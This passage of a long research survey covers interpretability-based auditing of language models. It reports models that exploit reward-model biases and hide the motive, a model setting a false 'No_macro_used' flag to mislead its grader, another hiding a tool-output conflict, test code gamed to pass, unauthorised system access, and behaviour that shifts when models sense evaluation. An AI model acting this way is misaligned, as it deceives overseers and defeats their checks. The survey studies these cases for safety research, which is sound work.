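They found signs of the second problem in two of their tests. After roughly the first 100 of 500 training steps, explanations became worse at identifying a book's period and at naming a method that the model could have used to solve a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving throughout. For secret words and concepts that the researchers had injected, the explanations improved for most of training, which fits the third reason.

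Results on their test for the influence of hints improved early and then levelled off. They suspect that activations contain little information about what a model would have done without a hint. Denamganaï's probe results are evidence against this as a general explanation, though they come from other models.

Chalnev found that when the answer to a sum had two digits, a linear probe on the activation identified the first digit every time. The decoder's description gave that digit in 52% of cases and never gave the whole answer. A digit and a hint are both easy to describe, so an NLA's failure to mention a variable does not show that the variable can't be put into words. Researchers could detect both omissions only because they had named the variable and trained a probe for it.

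Some variables may be impossible for the verbalizer to express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in a model during training. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can find it in the activations, and a verbalizer made from a copy of that model could be unable to describe it too. The researchers don't know how often this happens, but it had not been an obstacle in their audits. NLAs also don't show how representations are arranged, such as whether those for the days of the week form a ring.

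A variable that the text never mentions might be partly present in the remainder, h − AR(z), which accounts for 20% to 40% of the variance in the published NLAs. Like the errors of an SAE, the remainder could contain variables that matter to the model. It also contains everything the verbalizer could have described but didn't, and whatever the reconstructor failed to rebuild from a good description.

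## Tests on models with planted secrets

In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden trait into a model, and investigators who don't know the trait try to find it. Researchers call a model built this way a model organism. Auditing games come closest to measuring discovery fairly, because the investigators can't train a probe for a trait they don't know, and the builders know the trait and can count how often it is found.

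A tool's score in such a game is its uplift:

uplift = P(win with the tool) − P(win without it)

The investigators keep their other resources in both cases, including ordinary conversation with the model, so a tool can reveal a real variable and still score zero if the investigators would have found it by asking the model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses the same measure.

### A model that exploits its graders

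The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. Its target was the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku mentioned earlier, which they had trained to exploit the biases of reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the two stages of this training. Marks's team first added invented documents to the pretraining text that discussed a fictitious study, supposedly from the University of Oxford, listing 52 preferences shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as favoring recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

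An investigator who asks for a few recipes may well notice the chocolate. To win, the investigator has to discover that the model adds it because the model has learned that reward models give higher scores to such things.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the hidden objective. SAEs were among the tools, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the teams' success to inspecting active features. Anthropic later gave the interpretability tools less credit, saying that they worked by helping investigators trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. The two accounts are compatible, because the texts that activate a feature could include the Oxford documents, which reveal the objective.

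### Replacing the teams with agents

A person can play the game only once, and four teams are too few to compare tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), by Bricken and colleagues, therefore replaced the teams with a language-model agent that could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the win rate to 42%. Extra attempts alone could account for much of that gain, since at least one of four independent runs would succeed 43% of the time. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so both win rates may be lower on a new model.

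Interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning. But the SAE helped agents only when it was trained on the same data as the organism. Agents failed with an SAE trained on text that left out the Oxford documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The SAE may have served as a complicated search engine for incriminating text, or SAEs may learn only the concepts that their training text mentions directly and often. A company auditing its own model could train an SAE on all of the model's data, but that would not help with a trait that no document describes, such as one the model learned by combining many separate hints.

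### The 2026 rerun

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replayed the game with NLAs. They trained both the NLA and a new SAE only on generic text. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigating agent because it had no knowledge of the original game.

Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA and no access to the training data found the root cause in 12% to 15% of runs. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the answer, and read in the output that this was a known reward-model bias. The SAE had features for single biases, including chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Access to the SAE did not reliably raise the success rate in any condition.

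The result depended on the choice of layer. The researchers trained both tools just before the middle of the network, where Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through, the depth used for the paper's main evaluations, mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not have an earlier finding to guide them and could easily pick the wrong layer.

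Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agents' final reports with a rubric adapted from the 2025 study. The original rubric gave too little credit to evidence from the model's internals, so the researchers added a clause to credit it, tuned the rubric until Claude's grades matched their own on 22 reports, and then froze it. The change is reasonable, since the aim is to find the motive by any route, but it favours the kind of evidence an NLA supplies. It should have favoured SAEs too, but they still didn't help. Because the grader, agent and software are new, the 12% to 15% can't be compared with the earlier 13% or 42%.

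The NLA had one advantage over the SAE: it started as a copy of the organism, so its weights already held some knowledge of the Oxford study. The verbalizer might have recalled the study from its weights instead of reading it from the activation, as the decoder in Li and colleagues' experiment did with invented biographies. The source hardly matters to an investigator who only wants to know what the organism learned, but it does matter for the claim that the model represents reward-model bias while it writes a recipe. Two facts support that stronger claim. The feature that Lindsey and colleagues found by another method was active in every conversation they tested, and the NLAs at the later layer, which presumably had the same knowledge in their weights, did not mention reward models. Running the successful verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku would be a more direct check.

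NLAs did not significantly increase the number of quirks that agents found. They mainly helped agents connect quirks they had already noticed to their cause. NLAs gave no benefit to agents that could search only the pretraining text, because these agents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents with the data from every stage of training did worse, because they expected the problem to be in the later stages and mostly looked there. NLAs raised the win rate of these agents.

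### Fourteen secrets, 56 models

All of these figures concern a single secret. Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test by training copies of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant, PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and inventing citations about AI safety. For each behaviour, they trained one model on sample conversations and another on documents describing the behaviour. They then used two methods to train separate versions of each model not to confess, which gave 56 models. The more effective method, KTO, penalised confessions as well as rewarding discreet answers.

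The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The three best tools did not look inside the model. Each used a second language model to write many varied prompts, which the target then continued:

| Tool | Success |
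|---|---|
| Continuing plain text, without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose first words the tool supplied | 51.6% |
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |

Tools that read or changed activations were less useful, and their value depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Among models with the weaker protection against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on those trained on documents, but made almost no difference on those trained on conversations. On models trained with KTO, they lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points. The logit lens and SAEs helped little on any type of model.

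SAEs did help in some cases. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when a user discussed specific legislation. On one of the models trained on documents, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with an SAE. The agent used the SAE's features for AI governance to decide what to ask. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 when the first words of answers were supplied. None of the tools that used activations helped it find another behaviour, which was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the target wrote the user's messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

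A tool can score low even when it finds useful evidence, because the agent may not use it. One set of models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. The SAE found a directly relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Tools can also distract the agent. After steering meant to make them more honest, models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

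Plain prompting also succeeds partly because of how the secrets were planted. A model trained on documents about PRISM-4 tends to reproduce such documents when it continues plain text, and on these models the method won more than 80% of the time. On models trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### Secrets a model will not tell

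*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) studied models that use a secret but deny knowing it. One set of models played the secret-word game that researchers later used to test activation oracles. Another set followed an instruction written in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. The third set's secret, the user's gender, is the closest of the three to a hidden world-state variable. These models gave advice suited to a user of one gender, which they had to infer from training examples that never stated it.

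A small language model acted as the auditor. It knew what kind of secret to look for, and for gender it only had to choose between two answers. The researchers gave it one exchange with the model, with or without output from a tool. For SAEs, they chose features by the score

score = (average strength in the text) × log(1 / share of all tokens on which the feature is active)

The second factor favours rare features. With natural logarithms, a feature with strength 2 that is active on a tenth of tokens scores 4.6, while a feature with strength 1 that is active on one token in 10,000 scores 9.2.

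On ordinary prompts, the logit lens and SAEs improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same tools applied to the original model, which had no secret, did not help and sometimes misled the auditor. The Base64 task was a partial exception, because the original model could already decode some of the text. The comparison with the original model is good evidence that the tools detected something the secret training had added.

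When the researchers asked for the secret directly, plain prompting still worked better than tools that read activations, probably because a model can refuse to answer without representing the secret in its activations. Supplying the first words of an answer, such as "My secret is", or having the model write the user's next message revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Nearly every method did poorly at revealing the secret word, although asking for it in another language helped.

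An earlier draft of the study reported much stronger results for reading activations on the secret-word models. Cywiński and colleagues had trained those models without mixing in unrelated chats, which biased their activations towards the secret all the time. When they added ten times as many unrelated examples as secret ones to the training data, much of the advantage disappeared.

### A label for evaluation awareness

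Most planted secrets are the same in every conversation, but evaluation awareness, a model's representation that it is being tested, changes from one prompt to the next. Prompts are hard to label for evaluation awareness because a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request, and asking the model whether it is being tested changes the prompt.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to create the missing label. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 documents about a fictional family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers when they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training largely removed mentions of tests and the sign from the model's written reasoning. The researchers then built several tools on the original Qwen, so that the tools had no information about what the sign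 meant, and used them to try to predict from earlier activations whether the sign would appear.

The best version of each tool, reading the activation just before the model began to reason, had these AUROCs:

| Prompts | Linear probe | J-lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real users' chats) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
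| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The last two sets of prompts were designed to study evaluation awareness. No tool did clearly better than chance on Triggers. The scores in the table are inflated, because it shows the best of ten probes and 22 J-lens readouts. The BBH scores mean little because each of those prompts begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.97.

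The label may explain some of the failure. The sign does depend on the idea of evaluation, since telling the organism that it was not being evaluated cut the sign's rate to below 1% on every set of prompts where the researchers tried it. Without such a statement, however, the organism responded mainly to the format of exam questions. It added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but to only 5% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The original Qwen often suspected that harmful requests were meant to test its safety, and the organism was slightly less likely to produce the sign on prompts where the original had stated this suspicion. A tool that detected such suspicion would therefore score badly against the label, even though this kind of suspicion matters most in a safety test.

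Donnelly and colleagues consider their setting easy because the cues were obvious and the sign itself is a way of expressing awareness. They have built only one such model, so the result may not hold for others.

### Planted traits and natural ones

Builders usually plant a trait by briefly training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. *Would this change your answer?* says it is unclear whether uplift measured on such models transfers to behaviours that arise naturally. Szablewski and colleagues investigated part of this question by planting the same trait in different ways. They used three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They built most versions from OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose training data is public, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed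 it about equally often.

The quirks were much easier to find in some versions than in others, but no standard training method consistently made them easiest or hardest to find. For one version, the researchers imitated natural learning by working the quirk into OLMo's original training data instead of adding it afterwards. Activation oracles, steering and both lenses often revealed less in these models, and usually revealed far less in models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. SAEs produced so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

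Planting can also make a trait artificially hard to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) compared organisms that showed their planted behaviour about equally often but had lost different amounts of general ability. Across 19 of the OLMo models, the logit lens revealed more about the planted behaviour in models that scored higher on a general knowledge test (correlation 0.76). A tool's score may therefore be too low if the organism has lost general ability, or too high if it was narrowly trained, and nobody knows which error is larger for a given test.

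It is also uncertain whether a model organism believes its planted trait. In AuditBench, a system prompt tells the model that it is PRISM-4. A tool that finds Russian loyalties in the model's activations may have found only the model's representation of that character.

Most of these games can't measure how often an investigator would accuse an innocent model, because every model in them has something to find. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included innocent models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. Guessing at random would get all five right about 3% of the time. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide, and the test measured a whole audit rather than the contribution of any one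 tool.

The scoring is least suited to unanticipated variables. An investigator succeeds only by writing a sentence that matches the builders' description, so a variable that people have no word for could never be the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that Llama had quirks before they trained it, and that an agent may report one of those instead of the planted one. The grader would mark that report wrong, even though it could be a real discovery about the model.

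## Audits of frontier models

Investigators who find an unexpected variable in a finished commercial model have no list of planted secrets to check it against, so they have to look for support elsewhere, such as in the training data or in the model's response to an intervention. Most of the public examples come from Anthropic, which in 2025 began examining the internals of new Claude models before their release, first with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

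### Features that rose during training

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes what the company believed was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. The researchers trained an SAE on a version of the model saved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and checked that the SAE worked about as well on other versions. They then measured which features became more active between an early version and the finished model. OpenAI's researchers had similarly compared two versions of a model when they found the "toxic persona" feature.

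Some of the test prompts were honeypots, invented scenarios that give a model both a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. Four features stood out on tests of this kind:

- fake or suspicious content, which makes words such as "fraud" more likely
- fictional content
- machine-generated text, which promotes "lorem", the first word of a common placeholder text
- discussions of AI safety and the Rationalist movement

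All four were among the seven features that had risen most on a blackmail test. Someone still had to pick them out from lists that included "word fragments and partial tokens" and "colons after JSON field names in schemas", and none of the four is labeled "this is a test". The researchers had a reason to notice them, because the model had begun to write more often that someone was testing it. But on one set of honeypots, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the increases there can't have come from the model's own remarks. The features barely changed on ordinary documents.

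A second method used only the models' outputs. The researchers took the scores that two models gave each possible next token, before softmax, and exaggerated the difference:

amplified score = new + α × (new − old)

If Claude Sonnet 4 gives a word a score of 2 and Sonnet 4.5 gives it 3, the amplified score with α = 1 is 4. Text generated from the amplified scores mentioned testing more often than Sonnet 4.5's own text, and often sooner. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 had some tendency to mention testing even in some answers where it did not.

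The ability to recognise a test may not have been new in Sonnet 4.5. When the UK's AI Security Institute asked the model to recognise tests, it was not especially good at doing so compared with earlier models. Anthropic therefore thinks training may have made an existing variable more prominent.

### Suppressing the signs of a test

To find out whether these variables affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were SAE features, including the four above and one for "living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences between the activations for two prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". All 14 made the model mention testing less often on the honeypots, and some made it misbehave:

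| Test | Answers that mention a test | Misaligned actions, normal model | Misaligned actions, most effective suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Suppressing ten random features at the same strength caused no misaligned actions on the honeypots, so a strong disturbance alone does not explain the effect. This control does not fully cover the four prompt differences, which used other strengths. The researchers also tuned the strengths to get visible effects without garbling the text, so 8–9% is the top of a range they had tried to raise.

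Even then, Sonnet 4.5 did better than Sonnet 4, which misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage prompts. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains some, but not all, of the improvement between the two models. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression, and suppressing some directions made it misbehave more often than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the finished model, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the low rates of deception it measured.

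It is less clear what the suppressed directions represent. In one honeypot, Sonnet 4.5 could delete incriminating files before a compliance scan. It normally refused without mentioning a test, but it deleted the files when the researchers suppressed a direction associated with being tested. The model may have normally refused partly because it suspected a test, or the suppression may have impaired its reasoning. In another scenario, the researchers suppressed the feature for fake content, and the model used data marked "Do Not Use" while writing that this broke the rules, so it had evidently not lost track of them. But the most common failure was following harmful instructions, and a model that had merely become less suspicious would do that too, whether or not it had a concept of a test.

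None of the features that rose were for deception or secrecy. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test simply makes the model's ethical principles more prominent, though it says the search was too limited to rule out deliberate deception. *Claude Opus 4.6 system card part 2*, a commentary on LessWrong, quotes a comparable result for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, in which suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts but had limited effects on other tests.

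### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated this with NLAs. In a conversation where the model replied in Russian, the NLA's explanations repeatedly described the user as a non-native speaker whose first language was "really" Russian. These descriptions began before the word "vodka", the most obvious Russian cue in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

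They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often the explanations mentioned each language. The explanations mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model wrote anything in it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. An NLA that mentioned foreign languages at random would not produce this pattern.

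Because the idea was so persistent and had so little basis in the prompts, the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. If Russian prompts had been translated into English but their answers left in Russian, a model trained on many such pairs would learn to look for traces of the original language. The researchers later found such pairs in the training data.

This is the most convincing of the Opus 4.6 cases because the explanations led to a correct prediction about something outside the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine what question to an activation oracle would have led them to the same idea.

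The training data supports the diagnosis better than it supports the explanations' exact wording. The faulty examples would teach a model to detect a text's original language, which doesn't require a belief about the writer. The model may also have decided early which language to reply in, and counting the word "Russian" can't distinguish these possibilities. A belief about the user should have other effects too, such as on the model's assumptions about where the user lives. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would test the diagnosis itself.

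### A tool that returned the wrong answer

Automated tests had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored wrong or surprising tool outputs. In one test, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to its system prompt, users could not see the tool's output, but the model was supposed to report results accurately.

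The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later returned to its own answer. They referred to deception and to something being incorrect only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think that the model was registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive.

An attribution graph showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem. Its final answer drew on both this early result and the 492 returned by the tool, but more strongly on the early result.

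The graph confirms that the model calculated the answer in advance and used it, but it is much weaker evidence about intent. The argument that the model did not plan to deceive relies on finding no reference to deception at earlier tokens, and an NLA can omit a variable that a probe finds in the same activation. The graph also does not show why the model did not tell the user about the 492. To stop the behaviour, someone would need to know whether the model had failed to consider telling the user or had considered it and decided not to.

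### A flag for the grader

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity, because it considered the model too capable for general release. During training, the model was given a task and told not to use macros, which are stored sequences of commands. It used one anyway, and near the top of its script it set a variable called No_macro_used to True. The NLA explanations described reasoning about a presumed grader and using the variable to mislead it, although nothing the model wrote mentioned a grader.

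Anyone reading the script could see that the variable was false, but the evidence for a motive came only from the explanations. Without them, a reader might have attributed the variable to carelessness. The earlier experiment in which Opus 4.6 gave even numbers for a reward lends some support to the explanations, because editing the model's representation of the reward changed its answers. However, that experiment used a different model and stated the reward in the prompt, whereas Mythos Preview apparently inferred the grader for itself.

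Researchers can't read NLA explanations for every training conversation, so Anthropic also used SAE features to choose which conversations to examine. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the model's system card, an automated pipeline sampled conversations during post-training and flagged those in which features for reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness or distress were unusually active, at the 99th percentile. It then grouped the flagged conversations and filtered them for worrying behaviour. This can reveal unexpected episodes, but only if they activate features for concepts that someone chose in advance.

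*White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, describes an episode in which a feature for guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing was active on words such as "dishonest" while the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. This does not establish that the model judged its own conduct to be wrong, because the same feature might be active when the model reads about someone else's guilt. The summary also reports that positive emotions reduced the model's deliberation and led to more destructive actions. Positive emotion is a surprising variable for a safety team to have to watch, since most people would look for danger in anger or fear.

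### Testing a belief that nobody can observe

Researchers can confirm a diagnosis by finding faulty training data, but they have no similar record of whether a model thinks it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a scenario in which Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer is about to have it replaced and is also having an affair. The model did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning mentioned no suspicion of a test, but one NLA explanation included the thought that the scenario felt "constructed" and "designed to manipulate me".

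To test whether such explanations track a real state of the model, the researchers changed conditions that should make the model more or less suspicious and checked whether the suspicion measured by the NLA rose or fell accordingly. For each conversation, they generated explanations for 50 random tokens from the model's responses. A language model judged whether each explanation referred to an evaluation rather than just describing an exam-like task. If any of the 50 did, the researchers counted the model as aware of being evaluated in that conversation. The judge agreed with two researchers on 97% of the 186 explanations they graded by hand.

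*Evaluation against deployment.* The researchers compared 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities, with real conversations. They judged the model aware of being tested in two of 50 conversations from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and both were about designing evaluations. They treated this 4% as a rough noise level and found rates of awareness above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it was being tested. Some explanations named the benchmark.

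*Steering.* They took the difference in activations between a prompt saying the model was being tested and a matched prompt without that statement. On all six evaluations they tried, adding this direction at every layer raised the NLA's reading, and subtracting it lowered the reading. The six included two question-and-answer tests, MMLU and GPQA Diamond, on which the model never mentioned testing.

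Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to resemble real requests. For instance, a formal exam question about an unknown compound became a message from someone who had just made it in a lab and wanted help identifying it. The reading fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

All three manipulations moved the reading in the predicted direction, which would be hard to explain if the NLA were mentioning tests at random. They are weaker evidence that the model believed it was being tested. The first and third also change how much the text looks like a benchmark, and an NLA that inferred a test from the format of an exam question would give similar results even if the model had drawn no such conclusion. The second avoids this problem, but the researchers added the direction at every layer, including to the activation that the NLA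 read, so the explanations might mention testing for that reason alone.

The simplest alternative would be to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was an evaluation. The researchers caution that the model could then use the whole conversation to reach a conclusion it had not reached while responding, and that it might not answer honestly. They speculate that an NLA is less able to add inferences because it receives only one activation.

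### Why the percentages are not probabilities

The blackmail evaluation was the only one of the 16 in which the model wrote about being tested in more than 5% of conversations. It was also the only one where the NLA's explanations indicated a lower rate of test awareness than the model's own writing did. Part of the reason is that only 50 tokens were sampled from a response thousands of tokens long, and the remark about testing is only a few tokens long. But the explanations showed no awareness even at tokens right next to the remark, so the NLA also failed to detect a suspicion the model had just expressed.

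The figures also depend on an arbitrary rule. If each explanation has an independent chance q of mentioning a test, the share of conversations that count as aware is

share = 1 − (1 − q)^50

With q at 0.1%, the share is about 5%. Reading 500 tokens instead of 50 would raise it to 39%, even if the model stayed the same. A share of 20% therefore does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time or is 20% confident that it is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

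Comparisons near the 5% line need care. Ordinary use of Claude Code had two positives among 50 conversations, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation at 6% is not clearly different from ordinary use, though one at 40% would be.

### The rest of 2026

Later models gave auditors more reason to look for unspoken awareness. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. The company's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its safety argument the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

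In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). For its audits of such models, the company now has an investigator with interpretability tools review each conversation. A judge then gives a score from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the awareness to a specific choice the model made. As cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out, the share of conversations at that level has risen:

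| Model | Conversations scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures can't be compared with the NLA percentages for Opus 4.6, which come from a different rule. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the behaviour of Mythos 5.2, or in which direction. The scores partly answer this objection, since a score of 6 requires a link between the awareness and a choice. But a judge who reads about such a link has weaker evidence than researchers who suppress the awareness and see the choice change, as they did with Sonnet 4.5. Without such an experiment on Mythos 5.2, nobody can say how much to discount its good results.

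Real incidents have also created demand for explanations. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, as well as motivated reasoning by the models and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that, after these incidents and another at the UK's AI Security Institute, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

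In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks. The team now prioritises work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, including monitoring activations for misalignment that a model does not put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

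Reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so someone who monitors only the text could miss more of that reasoning. This increases the need for methods that read activations, but it doesn't make them more accurate. NLAs missed some of the suspicion that Opus 4.6 had openly written down.

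### Developers studying their own models

Comparable work at other companies is harder to find. Lindsey cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but that finding concerns text rather than activations. OpenAI did examine activations in its studies of the "toxic persona" and "provocative" features, but in models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. The Google DeepMind team that announced its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* took Anthropic's work as an example to follow. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda began with the audit of Sonnet 4.5, one of the case studies that had influenced him.

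Most of the evidence comes from one developer studying its own products. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the experiments, because they need the model's activations, earlier versions of it and sometimes its training data. In the Russian case, researchers needed the training data to confirm the diagnosis. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a partial workaround, which is to train model organisms that behave differently during evaluations and study those instead. Anthropic plans to work with METR, an independent evaluator, on a review of the 2026 incidents.

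Anthropic also chose which cases to publish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present theirs partly to show readers what NLA explanations look like, so they picked clear ones. Readers cannot tell from a handful of successes how many promising explanations led to no finding. This matters little for the Russian replies, because the faulty training examples exist regardless, but it matters more for the motive behind the No_macro_used variable, because the explanations themselves are the main evidence for it.

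## Discoveries checked against the outside world

The motive behind the No_macro_used variable, if there was one, existed only inside the model, so nobody can look for it anywhere else. But if a network's activations suggest a strong chess plan or a sign of disease in human blood, researchers can test the idea on a chessboard or on new patients without looking at the network again.

### Unexplained factors in AlphaZero

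AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network gives each possible move a probability and predicts the game's result, and a search program uses these estimates to explore lines of play. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used probes to find many human chess concepts in the network. They also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, an older unsupervised method, to look for concepts beyond their own list.

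A preprint of the work, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), gives the details. After each of its 20 blocks, the network holds 256 numbers for each square of the board, none of them negative. The method approximates the list z for one square as

z ≈ w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + ... + w_36 f_36

All squares and positions share the 36 factors f, and only the weights w change. No weight or factor can be negative. Because it uses 36 factors to represent 256 numbers, the method compresses the activation, unlike an SAE. The researchers fitted it to 10,000 positions, which gave 720 factors across the 20 blocks, and drew the weights on the board to see which squares each factor marked.

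One factor in the third block seemed to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Another marked possible diagonal moves, but in the first block it covered only moves of up to three squares. Chess players know these ideas well. Most factors in later blocks remained unexplained, perhaps because 36 was the wrong number of factors, because the network no longer stored information about a square at that square, or because the concepts were too complex.

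Human concepts also explain the later blocks least well. Probe accuracy typically stopped rising about halfway through the network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report that accuracy in another grandmaster-level network fell from up to 85% in early layers to between 50% and 65% in deeper ones. Those layers may hold concepts that people lack, or familiar ones in an unfamiliar form, as in Othello-GPT. McGrath and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether people could learn something new from such a network.

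### Concepts from better and worse plans

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, took up that question. They looked for concepts that explain a plan instead of a single position. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and compared it with worse lines that its search had considered. They then looked for a direction v that solves

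minimise |v_1| + |v_2| + ...
subject to v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every t

Here z_t⁺ is the activation after t moves of the preferred line, and z_t⁻ is the activation at the same depth in a worse one. If the plan's purpose is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. This is a convex optimisation problem, so a computer can solve it without getting stuck on an answer that is only locally the best. (As written, v = 0 also satisfies every condition, so a working version has to rule it out, for example by requiring a minimum gap.)

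Suppose the activations have three numbers, the required gap is 1, and subtracting a worse line's activations from the preferred line's gives (2, 0, −1). The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is (0.5, 0, 0). That solution fails on a second worse line whose difference is (−1, 0, −2), and the smallest one that fits both is (0.2, 0, −0.6). Each extra comparison rules out directions that fitted the earlier ones by accident.

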